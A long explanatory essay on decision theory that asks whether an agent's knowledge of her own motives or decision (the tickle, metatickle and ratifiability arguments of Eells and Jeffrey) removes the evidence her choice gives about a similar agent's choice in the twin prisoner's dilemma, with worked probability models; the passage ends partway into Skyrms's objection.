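# Does Knowing Your Own Reasoning Remove the Evidence Your Choice Gives About a Similar Agent?

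## The twin dilemma, partial correlation and screening off

The tickle defence is an argument in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. It concerns choices that are evidence of something the chooser cannot affect. According to the argument, a person who already knows what is moving her to act learns nothing more from the act itself, so she should ignore its value as evidence when she decides. Philosophers know it best as a reply to an invented medical case about smoking. It also applies to the prisoner's dilemma when two people who think alike play it once, since each could take her own choice as evidence of the other's.

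### The game and its twin version

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom chooses without knowing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the version with prison sentences as payoffs. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

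The game is easier to work with in an additive form. Each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c and both are positive. To cooperate is to pay; to defect is to keep one's money. My own payoffs are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | b − c | −c |
| I defect | b | 0 |

In either column, I do better by exactly c if I defect, so game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. But b − c is more than 0, so two cooperators do better than two defectors. Swapping goods can have the same structure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, each prefers the other's colour, and each must decide alone whether to give the cap away. Each is better off keeping their own cap, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they swap than if they both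 keep their caps.

Now let the players be psychological twins. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, an agent and her twin know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations. They choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate, so neither choice has any effect on the other. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. ("Twin" here means a likeness of thought. Experimenters have also run the game with biological twins, who cooperate more often than strangers do, but nobody seems to think they do so because of the arguments below.)

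These payoffs fit the additive form. Defecting always adds $1,000 to a player's payoff, and the other player's cooperation always adds $1,000,000, so c is 1,000 and b is 1,000,000. Each player also starts with $1,000, which doesn't affect the comparison.

Three theories of rational choice give advice about this case:

- **Evidential decision theory.** The agent should choose the act that would be the best news. To learn that she had cooperated would be to learn that her twin had almost certainly cooperated too, which is worth far more to her than the extra thousand. She cooperates.
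- **Causal decision theory.** The agent should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore what it merely indicates. Nothing she does can change her twin's choice, and defecting pays $1,000 more either way, so she defects. Her twin reasons identically, and both go home with $1,000.
- **Functional decision theory.** The agent should choose as if she were setting the output of the reasoning that both players are running. If that reasoning ends in cooperation, they both cooperate, and if it ends in defection, they both defect. She cooperates, though not because cooperating would be good news.

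### How much correlation is enough

Perfect twins are an extreme case. Most similar agents are only partly alike, so an evidential decision theorist needs to know how alike they must be for cooperation to be worthwhile.

Evidence of this kind does not require a causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the second toss becomes more likely, although the first toss does not affect the second. The first result is evidence about the bias, which affects both tosses. Similarly, my cooperating may be evidence about how people like me handle this sort of problem.

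Call the probability that the other cooperates, given that I cooperate, p. Call the probability that the other cooperates, given that I defect, q. The correlation strength d is the gap between them:

d = p − q

If I cooperate, I pay c for certain and receive b with probability p, so my expected payoff is pb − c. If I defect, I pay nothing and receive b with probability q, so my expected payoff is qb. Cooperating is ahead when pb − c is greater than qb. Rearranging gives (p − q)b > c, and therefore the evidential rule:

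cooperate when d > c/b

Only d, the difference between the two conditional probabilities, determines whether a player should cooperate at a given threshold. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, the threshold c/b is 1/3. An optimist who expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever she does has a d of zero, so she should defect. A pessimist who puts the probability at 0.40 if she cooperates and 0.05 if she defects has a d of 0.35, just above the threshold. She should cooperate, because her expected payoff is 0.20 if she does and 0.15 if she defects.

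The rule is this simple because, with additive payoffs, cooperating lowers my payoff by the same amount whatever the other agent does. Prison terms need not work that way. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives a version where two confessors get five years each, two silent prisoners get one year each, and a lone confessor goes free while the silent partner serves eight. Silence adds one year to a prisoner's sentence if the partner is silent and three if the partner confesses. With an 80 percent chance that the partner will choose alike, a prisoner can expect 2.4 years for silence and 4 for confession, so the evidential theorist stays silent. But unlike with additive payoffs, the same d can lead to different verdicts here. Suppose d is 0.4. If the partner's chance of silence is 1 when I am silent and 0.6 when I confess, I should be silent. If the two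 chances are 0.4 and 0, I should confess.

It is often natural to describe similarity by a single number, the probability r that the other player will do whatever I do. Then p = r and q = 1 − r, so d = 2r − 1. The next table gives the expected payoffs at four values of r, first with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, then with the dollar payoffs of the twin dilemma.

| Chance of matching (r) | d | Cost 1, benefit 3: cooperate / defect | Dollar payoffs: cooperate / defect |
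|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 1,000,000 / 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 / 0.6 | 800,000 / 201,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 1.2 | 600,000 / 401,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 500,000 / 501,000 |

With the small payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player matches me more than two times in three. With the dollar payoffs, c/b is 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001, so any matching probability above 50.05 percent is enough. Even a correlation too faint to notice in practice would meet that threshold.

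### Lewis on imperfect replicas

The philosopher David Lewis saw in a short 1979 paper, "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem", that the problem requires little similarity between the agents. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already acted, so her choice cannot change the contents.

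Lewis turned Newcomb's problem into the prisoner's dilemma by a chain of small substitutions, which Woodward (2006) sets out in order to criticise in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Both problems offer me a thousand, which I can take or leave. In both, I may also get a million, and nothing I do now affects whether I get it. They differ only in what the million depends on. In Newcomb's problem, I get it if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis argued that it hardly matters whether anyone actually makes a prediction, as long as some process takes place that could be the basis for one. Watching a replica of me face the same choice would be such a process, and the replica could be another person in a similar situation. So I get my million if and only if the other person leaves their thousand, which is the prisoner's dilemma.

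A closer replica makes a better predictor, but Lewis held that the two conceptions of rationality conflict even when the agent thinks the process will "do little better than chance". The 50.05 percent figure supports this for these payoffs. Lewis did not favor cooperation here, and thought it rational to take the thousand in both problems.

Woodward objects that real-life prisoner's dilemmas, such as trade disputes and price wars, are repeated games, in which taking the thousand every time is a poor strategy. This objection counts against Lewis's further claim that Newcomb problems are common in everyday life, but it does not apply to a dilemma that two similar agents play only once.

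### Screening off

So far, d has been the correlation from the viewpoint of an agent who knows little more than that she and the other player are alike. She may know more, and extra knowledge can make a correlation vanish.

An example adapted from *Causal decision theories*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, involves a garden with a sprinkler on a timer. The season affects how often it rains and, separately, how often the sprinkler runs, but the rain and the sprinkler don't affect each other. Half the year is dry and half is wet. In the dry half, it rains on 10 percent of days and the sprinkler runs on 80 percent. In the wet half, it rains on 60 percent of days and the sprinkler runs on 10 percent. Someone who doesn't know the season can learn something about the sprinkler from whether it is raining. If it is, the chance that the sprinkler runs that day is 20 percent; if it is not,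 the chance is about 58 percent. Once she learns that it is the dry season, the chance is 80 percent whether or not she sees rain.

The season screens off the rain from the sprinkler. In general, K screens off A from B when, given K, learning A does not change the probability of B:

P(B given K and A) = P(B given K)

Similarly, anyone who knows that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time learns nothing about the second toss from the first.

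Knowing the season screens off the rain from the sprinkler, but partial knowledge removes only part of the correlation. If the woman in the garden is only 90 percent sure that it is the dry season, the chance that the sprinkler runs is 52 percent when it rains and about 77 percent when it does not. The gap has shrunk from 38 points to 25.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle

The medical case goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose, borrowing Schwarz's probabilities, that she puts her chance of cancer at 80 percent if she smokes and 20 percent if she does not. Refraining then has an expected value of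 $800,000 and smoking one of $201,000, the same figures as for a player who faces an 80 percent match in the twin dilemma. Evidential decision theory seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid a bad sign, and nearly everyone thinks this is wrong. According to the tickle reply, the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and the agent can feel whether she has this urge (the "tickle"). Its presence or absence is already evidence about whether she has the lesion, and her choice adds nothing to that evidence. Her chance of cancer is therefore the same whether she smokes or not, so smoking comes out $1,000 ahead and the evidential theorist can smoke.

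The same analysis applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever makes the two agents think alike replaces the lesion, the motives and beliefs that the agent finds in herself when she considers what to do replace the urge, and the other player's choice replaces the cancer. If knowing her own motives screens off her act from the other player's, d falls to zero and the evidential theorist defects along with the causal one. The screening might also be incomplete, as it was for the woman who was not quite sure of the season. The agent should compare c/b with the residual correlation, which is the value of d after she has taken her self-knowledge into account. A fall in d from 0.6 to 0.2 would change her choice if c/b is 1/3, but not if it is 0.001.

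Philosophers who accept the tickle reply for the smoking lesion disagree about how far it extends. Ellery Eells, who developed the reply in the early 1980s, also applied it to Newcomb's problem and concluded that an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes. Arif Ahmed, a present-day defender of evidential decision theory, accepts the reply for the lesion but, as Schwarz reports in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, still holds that the theory recommends cooperating in some prisoner's dilemmas. If the reply works for the lesion, does it also remove the reason to cooperate with a similar agent?

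## The argument that knowing one's motives makes the two choices independent

The original tickle reply relies on an urge that the smoker can feel, but someone who faces a prisoner's dilemma may feel no such urge. Ellery Eells made the reply more general in a 1981 article and a 1982 book, *Rational Decision and Causality*. He replaced the felt urge with the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains that Eells thought a sophisticated decision maker always has a metatickle.

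### Eells's argument

Eells assumes that when an act is correlated with something it cannot affect, the two have a common cause, such as the lesion or whatever made two agents similar. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, he says that such a cause can get a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act come out best when she evaluates her options. If the cause didn't affect her beliefs and desires, it wouldn't affect her evaluation, and so wouldn't change what she does.

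The argument has three premises, the last of which often goes unstated:

1. The common cause influences a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows this.
2. She knows what her beliefs and desires are.
3. Nothing except the common cause connects her act with the other agent's.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in probabilities. Let T be the hidden cause, M a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, A her cooperating and B the other agent's cooperating. By the first premise, once M is given, the presence or absence of T makes no difference to the act:

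P(A given M and T) = P(A given M and not T)

By the second premise, the agent is already certain of M, so from her point of view A is simply independent of T. Independence runs in both directions. If T tells her nothing about A, then A tells her nothing about T, and she cannot treat her own cooperation as a sign of the hidden cause. By the third premise, her act could only have been evidence about the other agent by being evidence about T. Therefore:

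P(B given M and A) = P(B given M)

So M screens off her act from the other agent's, d is zero, and evidential decision theory tells her to defect.

Two sisters who grew up in a trusting household play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Their upbringing made them both trusting and generous, and each sister's choice depends on how strong these traits are in her. Before the elder sister examines her motives, she could reasonably take her own cooperation as evidence that the upbringing had a strong effect, and therefore that the younger will cooperate too. Once she knows how trusting and generous she is, she learns nothing more about the upbringing from her choice. She may now be confident that her sister will cooperate, but if she puts the probability at 0.9, she puts it at 0.9 whether she herself cooperates or defects, so she should defect.

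The payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about, which limits what the shared attitudes can be. A sister who enjoyed giving more than she valued what she gave up would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. The upbringing must therefore influence their choices through a weaker liking for giving, or through beliefs, such as a belief about how much the two of them have in common.

### A shared trait, imperfectly known

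Eells's conclusion is about an agent who knows her motives completely. A small model shows what happens when she knows them only in part.

Suppose that a hidden trait has a cooperative form and an uncooperative form, and that both agents have the same form. Each acts on the trait with probability q. Whether one of them acts against it has no bearing on whether the other does. After looking into her own mind, the agent has a credence, or degree of belief, of p that the trait is the cooperative one. (These are new uses of p and q, which stood for two conditional probabilities in the derivation of the evidential rule.)

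She can cooperate either by having the cooperative trait and acting on it or by having the other trait and acting against it:

P(I cooperate) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The chance that both agents cooperate is:

P(we both cooperate) = pq² + (1 − p)(1 − q)²

The other agent is just as likely to cooperate as she is, because they share the trait and act on it equally reliably. This makes d easy to calculate. The probability that the other cooperates given that I do is P(we both cooperate) divided by P(I cooperate). The probability that the other cooperates given that I defect is P(I cooperate) − P(we both cooperate), divided by P(I defect). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

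d = [P(we both cooperate) − P(I cooperate)²] / [P(I cooperate) × P(I defect)]

Putting in the two expressions above turns the top line into p(1 − p)(2q − 1)², so:

d = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)² / [P(I cooperate) × P(I defect)]

The next table sets q at 0.9, so that each agent acts on the trait nine times in ten.

| Credence in the cooperative trait (p) | Other cooperates, given that I cooperate | Other cooperates, given that I defect | d |
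|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.640 |
| 0.8 | 0.878 | 0.346 | 0.532 |
| 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.643 | 0.252 |
| 0.99 | 0.899 | 0.833 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent has no idea which trait she has. If she cooperates, her credence in the cooperative trait rises to 0.9, and she expects the other agent to cooperate with probability 0.82. If she defects, that probability is 0.18. In the last row, she is certain of her trait and learns nothing from her act, as Eells claims. In the rows between, the correlation falls slowly at first. When the agent is 80 percent sure of her trait, d is still five-sixths of its value in the first row. The figures would be the same for an agent who is equally sure that she has the uncooperative trait, except that the other agent would be more likely to defect.

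With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, d drops below the threshold of 1/3 once she is more than about 92 percent sure of her trait. At 95 percent, her expected payoff is 1.69 if she cooperates and 1.93 if she defects, so the evidential theorist defects, as the causal theorist does, even without complete self-knowledge.

With the dollar payoffs of the twin dilemma, the threshold is 0.001, so an agent must be far more certain of her trait for defecting to be the better choice. If she is 99 percent sure, she can expect about $899,000 if she cooperates and $834,000 if she defects. Defecting has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that she has misread herself is below about 1 in 7,000.

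The formula can also be read in a way that makes these results less surprising. Its bottom line, P(I cooperate) × P(I defect), measures how uncertain the agent is about her own act, and it is equal to a sum:

p(1 − p)(2q − 1)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the trait, which she shares with the other agent. The second comes from the chance of acting against the trait, which each agent does independently. So d is the fraction of her uncertainty about her own act that concerns something the two agents have in common. Being nearly sure what she will do isn't enough to make d small, because the little doubt that remains may be mostly about the shared trait. If q is 0.99 instead of 0.9, an agent who is 99 percent sure of her trait has a d of 0.49 instead of 0.07, and at the dollar payoffs the chance of a misreading must be below about 1 in 97,000. (If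 the agents are alike because they run the same calculation, q may be close to 1, a case that needs separate treatment.)

Partial self-knowledge therefore shrinks the correlation, and in this model only complete self-knowledge removes it.

### Agents who do not know their own motives

David Lewis questioned the premises in 1981, as did Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983), to which Eells replied in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis, and later John Pollock, pointed out that some agents do not choose on the basis of their beliefs and desires, or do not know what these are. These agents still have to make decisions, and a theory of rational choice ought to prescribe the right ones.

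Most people are probably like this to some degree. In *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that nobody identifies their own credences and desires with perfect reliability. People can be ignorant of their own biases, and in a sudden crisis they may be unable to work out what they want. Even when calm, no one can distinguish two credences that differ only in the ninth decimal place.

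That last difference would hardly matter in a prisoner's dilemma, and Eells's argument does not always need perfect self-knowledge. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1988) states the premise as requiring an agent who is fully aware of her beliefs and desires, "or fully-enough aware". In the model, she is aware enough if the residual correlation is below c/b. A reflective person seems able to be 95 percent sure of her motives, which is enough when c/b is one third. I doubt that anyone's introspection is good enough for the dollar payoffs.

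Armendt, a causal theorist, accepts that an agent can come to know a great deal about herself but rejects the assumption that she must have this knowledge to be rational. Someone could reason correctly from her beliefs and desires and still be wrong about what some of them are. Eells seems to have taken this objection seriously. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Eells's remark that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents."

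Isaacs and Levinstein's own proposal suggests a way round the problem. They think a decision theory should evaluate acts using the agent's credences conditional on the beliefs, desires and options she actually has, even if she doesn't know she has them. In the twin dilemma, a version of evidential decision theory based on this proposal would treat M as given whether or not the agent had discovered it. If Eells's other premises hold, d would then be zero without any introspection. But the agent could no longer work out for herself what the theory recommends. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this consequence because agents who are unsure of their own minds cannot follow ordinary decision theories perfectly either. Eells's defence, by contrast, was meant to show that an agent who uses the ordinary evidential rule and knows herself will choose as the causal theorist does.

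### Causes that bypass motives

Better introspection would not help if the common cause could affect the act without going through beliefs and desires. In Armendt's deliberately silly example, an agent believes that in a random 1 percent of her decisions, space aliens influence her choice in ways that do not wholly depend on her beliefs and desires. She cannot detect the influence before she chooses. In the other 99 percent she chooses without alien influence and is perfectly rational, but even then she doesn't know that her choice depends only on her motives, so the first premise fails.

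This matters in the twin dilemma only if the outside influence affects both agents alike. Suppose the agent in the model knows for certain that she has the cooperative trait, with q still at 0.9. Suppose also that in 1 percent of games the aliens toss a coin and make both players cooperate or both defect. The aliens raise d from zero to about 0.04, which is well below a threshold of 1/3 but more than forty times the threshold for the dollar payoffs.

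A less fanciful version concerns slips, where a person decides on one act but does the other. A tremble, which is a slip that affects one agent independently of the other, doesn't undermine Eells's argument, because its cause has no bearing on the other agent. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a twin dilemma in which the slips are correlated, so that whatever might make one prisoner fail to carry out his decision is likely to affect the other in the same direction. In this case, full knowledge of one's motives can screen off the decision, but not the act.

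The slips need not be common. Suppose both sisters have decided to defect and the elder is sure of this, but each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cooperating by mistake. If the elder cooperates, the younger has a 0.4 chance of cooperating too, and if the elder defects, that chance is less than 1 in 1,000. So d is about 0.4, and at a threshold of 1/3 evidential decision theory ranks cooperating above defecting, even though neither sister's decision is in doubt.

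Eells and Elliott Sober replied in 1986 that a rational agent should regard the direction of her slips as random with respect to the outcome she cares about. Armendt turns this into a condition called symmetric fallibility. In the sisters' case, it would require that, whatever the younger sister does, the elder is just as likely to decide to cooperate but defect by mistake as to decide to defect but cooperate by mistake. The two kinds of mistake then cancel out, so her acts are no better a guide to her sister's behaviour than her decisions are. Van Fraassen's case violates the condition.

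Eells and Sober defend the condition by appealing to the purpose of decision theory. They argue that if an agent believes her act will be made to match the other's however her deliberation turns out, she should not think that standards of rational decision apply to her problem. They add that causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory in such a case only to the extent that the case is unsuitable for either.

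Armendt accepts this for an agent who will end up performing the same act whatever she decides. But correlated slips can be rare. In the example above, the sisters carry out their decisions 999 times in 1,000, and it would be strange to tell them that rational choice is irrelevant. Armendt argues that even if suitability comes in degrees, evidential decision theory still gives the wrong answer in problems that are suitable to a considerable degree.

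I think Armendt wins this exchange, but the point may not affect many real cases. Sobel, himself a critic of the tickle defence, doubts that anyone could make van Fraassen's story plausible. A stroke or a dose of a truth drug might stop a prisoner from doing what he had decided to do, but it is hard to see why he would think this happens to him if and only if it happens to the other prisoner. The story would fit two copies of a machine with the same fault better than it fits two people.

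### Causes that change the decision rule

A common cause could also affect how an agent gets from her beliefs and desires to a choice. Suppose some people are inclined by temperament to ask which act pays more whatever the other person does, while others ask what would happen if everyone like them did the same. Two people with the same beliefs about the game and the same desire for money could then choose differently. P(A given M and T) would no longer equal P(A given M and not T). The elder sister could know all her beliefs and desires and still learn something about her temperament, and therefore about her sister's, from what she chooses.

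Eells considered this possibility in the 1982 book, in a passage that Khan quotes. He says the agent believes that the common cause influences her reasoning too little to affect which act turns out to be correct given her beliefs and desires. Her rationality has other sources, such as her training and genetic make-up, and she believes that their influence "will be overwhelming".

This reply is reasonable for a lesion. There is no reason for a growth that gives people a taste for cigarettes to affect how they weigh costs and benefits, and if it did, their education would presumably outweigh the effect. The reply is much weaker for similar agents. Sisters share many of their genes and much of their early training, and the twins in Yudkowsky and Soares's version are alike specifically in how they reason. The more completely training and genes determine how an agent reasons, the more her reasoning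 resembles that of someone with the same training and genes. Here training and genes are the common cause, so she can't rule out its influence by citing them as the sources of her rationality.

Eells could answer that M should include the agent's decision rule as well as her beliefs and desires, so that it might screen off her act after all. Paul Horwich objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that she may know her choice comes from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it, and that she may doubt that she maximises expected utility. Her choice would then be evidence about what kind of reasoner she is. Eells responded with a version of the defence in which the agent learns about herself by following her own deliberation.

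The first premise is therefore strongest for agents who are alike in temperament or upbringing, as long as the likeness shows up in what they believe and want, and weakest for agents who are alike in how they think.

### The right act for the wrong reason

If all the premises hold, evidential decision theory recommends defecting, as causal decision theory does. Eells counted this agreement in favour of the evidential theory, which could now give the causal theorist's recommendations without using causation in its rule for choosing. But many causal theorists think the evidential theory reaches the right answer by luck.

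A causal theorist defects because cooperating costs money and does nothing to make the other agent cooperate. This is equally true whether or not the agent knows her own mind. In the model, with a threshold of 1/3, an evidential theorist cooperates when she is 80 percent sure of her trait and defects when she is 95 percent sure. Her act has the same effects in both cases, but she would learn less from it when she is 95 percent sure. In *Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis (1981) complained that evidential theory commends an irrational policy of managing the news. On this view, the agent is still following that policy when she defects at 95 percent, because she defects only since cooperating would no longer give her enough good news to outweigh its cost.

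This is not a problem for an evidential theorist, because the theory always lets advice depend on information, including information about oneself. Someone who thinks cooperating is sensible at 80 percent will see nothing wrong with changing her mind at 95. But Eells cannot use this answer, because the defence was meant to show that evidential theory agrees with causal theory, and in the model the two disagree at 80 percent. The claim to do without causation also needs qualifying. The evidential rule doesn't mention causes, but the agent reaches Eells's conclusion only because she believes that whatever she shares with the other agent can affect her act only through her motives, which is a belief about causes.

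Sobel has a further objection, which applies even if self-knowledge always makes an agent's act independent of the things the act cannot affect. A man at the cinema badly wants popcorn but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. He believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, when and only when there is popcorn. He also believes he is so suggestible that he will go to the lobby if and only if the signal has influenced him. His going would therefore be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. Staying in his seat would be bad if there is popcorn and so-so if there is none.

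Sobel says the man should stay where he is, since he is nearly sure that there is no popcorn. Under evidential decision theory, he should go to the lobby. Suppose he notices himself leaning that way. He becomes more confident that he will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. By the end he may be nearly certain of both, so that going gives him no further evidence about the popcorn. His choice is then independent of whether there is popcorn, as Eells said it would be, but he is already on his way to the lobby because he treated his inclination as evidence before he reached that point.

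The prisoner's dilemma differs from the popcorn case because defecting is better for the agent whatever the other agent does. If the two choices are independent, she should therefore defect whether she expects the other to cooperate or to defect. Sobel accepts that Eells's conclusion follows in problems of this kind, so the popcorn case counts against a general agreement between the two theories but not against the argument for defecting against a similar agent. That argument requires only that the choices be independent, and they may not be for an agent who knows her beliefs and desires but not yet her decision.

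## The argument from watching one's own deliberation

An agent can know all her motives and still not know what she will do. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* gave evidential decision theory its standard form, thought that she becomes surer of her decision as she deliberates and is nearly certain of it before she acts. Huttegger quotes a 1981 article in which Jeffrey applies this to two prisoners. Jeffrey wrote that once a prisoner knows his own decision, he knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will know after he has acted.

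Eells's argument from motives needed a common cause that works through beliefs and desires. Jeffrey's argument needs no story about causes, because the knowledge that screens off the act is the agent's own estimate of what she is about to do. (Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own acts. The arguments below assume that she can.)

### Deciding and performing

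Jeffrey turned the idea into a test for acts by separating the decision to do something from doing it. A person might decide to confess, for example, but have a stroke before she can speak. An option is ratifiable if, assuming the agent has finally decided on it, performing it has at least as high an expected payoff as performing anything else. Jeffrey's rule was to make ratifiable decisions or, in a phrase Sobel quotes, to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

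In Jeffrey's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner is nearly sure that the other will choose as he does. He also believes that, given his decision, a slip in carrying it out would give him no evidence about what the other will do.

Suppose the prisoner has decided to confess. He is then nearly sure that the other prisoner will confess too, and would still be nearly sure if he failed to carry out his decision. He would get about four years by confessing and about ten by staying silent, so confessing is ratifiable. Now suppose he has decided to stay silent, and so expects the other to stay silent. He would get about one year by staying silent but would probably go free if he confessed. Silence is therefore not ratifiable, and by Jeffrey's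 rule he should confess.

The result is the same for the additive payoffs, however strong the correlation is. Let p again be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that I cooperate, and q the probability that it cooperates given that I defect. If we ignore the small chance of a slip, then after I decide to cooperate, the other's chance of cooperating is p whichever act I perform, so cooperating is worth pb − c and defecting is worth pb. After I decide to defect, the two acts are worth qb − c and qb. Defecting is better by c in both cases, even if p is 0.99 and q is 0.01.

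The test does not weaken the correlation. A decision to cooperate is still strong evidence that the other agent will cooperate, and still much better news than a decision to defect. But under Jeffrey's rule the agent may not compare the two decisions in this way, and must instead compare performances with her decision held fixed. An evidential theorist could object that the decision is the very thing she has to settle. Sobel therefore calls the rule a revision of evidential decision theory, not a defence of it.

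### The case that Jeffrey conceded

By Sobel's account, Jeffrey still thought in 1981 that the rule solved the problem, but had changed his mind by the time he finished the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* in 1983. In that edition, Jeffrey writes that the rule gives the right answer in "many (alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, and Sobel suspects that he inserted the words in brackets at the last minute.

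Jeffrey had changed his mind because of van Fraassen's example of two prisoners whose slips, or failures to carry out their decisions, are correlated. If one prisoner has decided to confess but finds himself silent, he should now expect the other to be silent too, and so expect one year in prison rather than ten. If he confesses as planned, he should expect four years, so confessing fails the test of ratifiability. Silence passes, because after deciding to stay silent he can expect one year if he does so and four if he slips. Jeffrey remained sure that the prisoner ought to confess, so he had to admit that the rule gives the wrong answer here. In a note to *Decision*, a later book chapter, he wrote that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases."

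Sobel holds that the mere possibility of such a case is enough to refute the rule. He also thinks the popcorn case, which he uses against Eells, is a better objection to Jeffrey. The man in the cinema is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, and ought to stay in his seat. Suppose he decides to stay, then learns that he is on his way to the lobby. The natural explanation is that the hidden signal has moved him, in which case there is popcorn and he does well to go. Staying is therefore not ratifiable. But if he had decided to go and then failed to, the explanation would be an accident unrelated to popcorn. Going is therefore ratifiable, and under the rule he should go to the lobby.

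Something similar could happen to the two sisters who share an upbringing. Suppose the elder decides to defect but, at the last moment, finds herself handing over the money. The most likely explanation is that their upbringing influences her more than she realised, and it may well influence her sister just as much. Her slip is therefore evidence about her sister, and it is much more plausible than a pair of matching strokes.

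Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that does not involve slips. The agent conditions on the act itself, then compares how each alternative would have done in the world as that act indicates it to be. In the twin dilemma, an agent who cooperates should think that the other cooperates with probability p, so she expects pb − c but would have expected pb had she defected. Cooperating is never ratifiable on this definition, even if slips are correlated. But to apply it, she must first decide which facts her act cannot influence, and hold those fixed while she varies the act. Jeffrey had hoped to avoid such judgments. Skyrms points out that an agent who has made them can find the right act more simply with causal decision theory.

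### Deliberation as a process

Ratifiability concerns the agent's opinions once she has decided. It leaves open how she gets there, or whether an agent who follows the evidential rule would get there at all. Eells and Skyrms both tried to answer this by modelling deliberation in steps:

1. The agent has a probability x that she will end up cooperating.
2. She works out the expected payoff of each act, using her current values of p and q.
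3. She raises x if cooperating has the higher expected payoff, lowers it if defecting does, and leaves it alone if they are equal.
4. What she has learned about herself may change p and q, so she goes back to the second step.

Huttegger calls the third step Skyrms's law of motion. It makes sense for an agent who expects to follow the evidential rule and treats her current figures as the best estimate of her final ones.

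Suppose p and q stay fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, so d is 0.6, and that the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3. Cooperating is then ahead by 3 × 0.6 − 1, or 0.8, at every step, so x climbs to 1. Deliberation makes her certain of her choice but doesn't change the case for cooperating.

Eells and Jeffrey held that p and q would change, because the agent learns about herself as she becomes surer of her choice. Jeffrey's *Decision* illustrates how this could happen with a model of Newcomb's problem that also fits the twins. In the twins' version, each twin chooses by drawing a ticket from the same urn and putting it back. The tickets are marked "cooperate" or "defect" in an unknown proportion. If the agent at first finds every proportion equally likely, p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, so d is 1/3. As she deliberates, her opinion about the urn shifts towards one extreme, such as every ticket being marked "cooperate".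 Jeffrey measures the shift by a number t that starts at zero, and his assumptions imply that d = 1/(t + 3). At t = 997, she is 99.9 percent sure that she will cooperate, and d is 0.001, the threshold for the dollar payoffs. Beyond that point, defecting has the higher expected payoff, even though she is almost certain that she will cooperate.

Jeffrey used this kind of reasoning against Douglas Hofstadter, who had argued in 1983 that rational prisoners should cooperate because they can expect to reach the same answer, like two bright children doing the same sum. Jeffrey replied that the chance of the other prisoner reaching an answer, given that I reach it, changes as I become surer of my own answer. In this later work, he held that such a prisoner does not face a genuine decision, because she is trying to find out what is already moving her. He did not conclude that she should confess.

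### Skyrms's objection

In 1982, Skyrms asked what happens when an agent follows the law of motion and d shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about her choice. She may never reach certainty, so she may not end up defecting, even though the correlation would disappear at that point.

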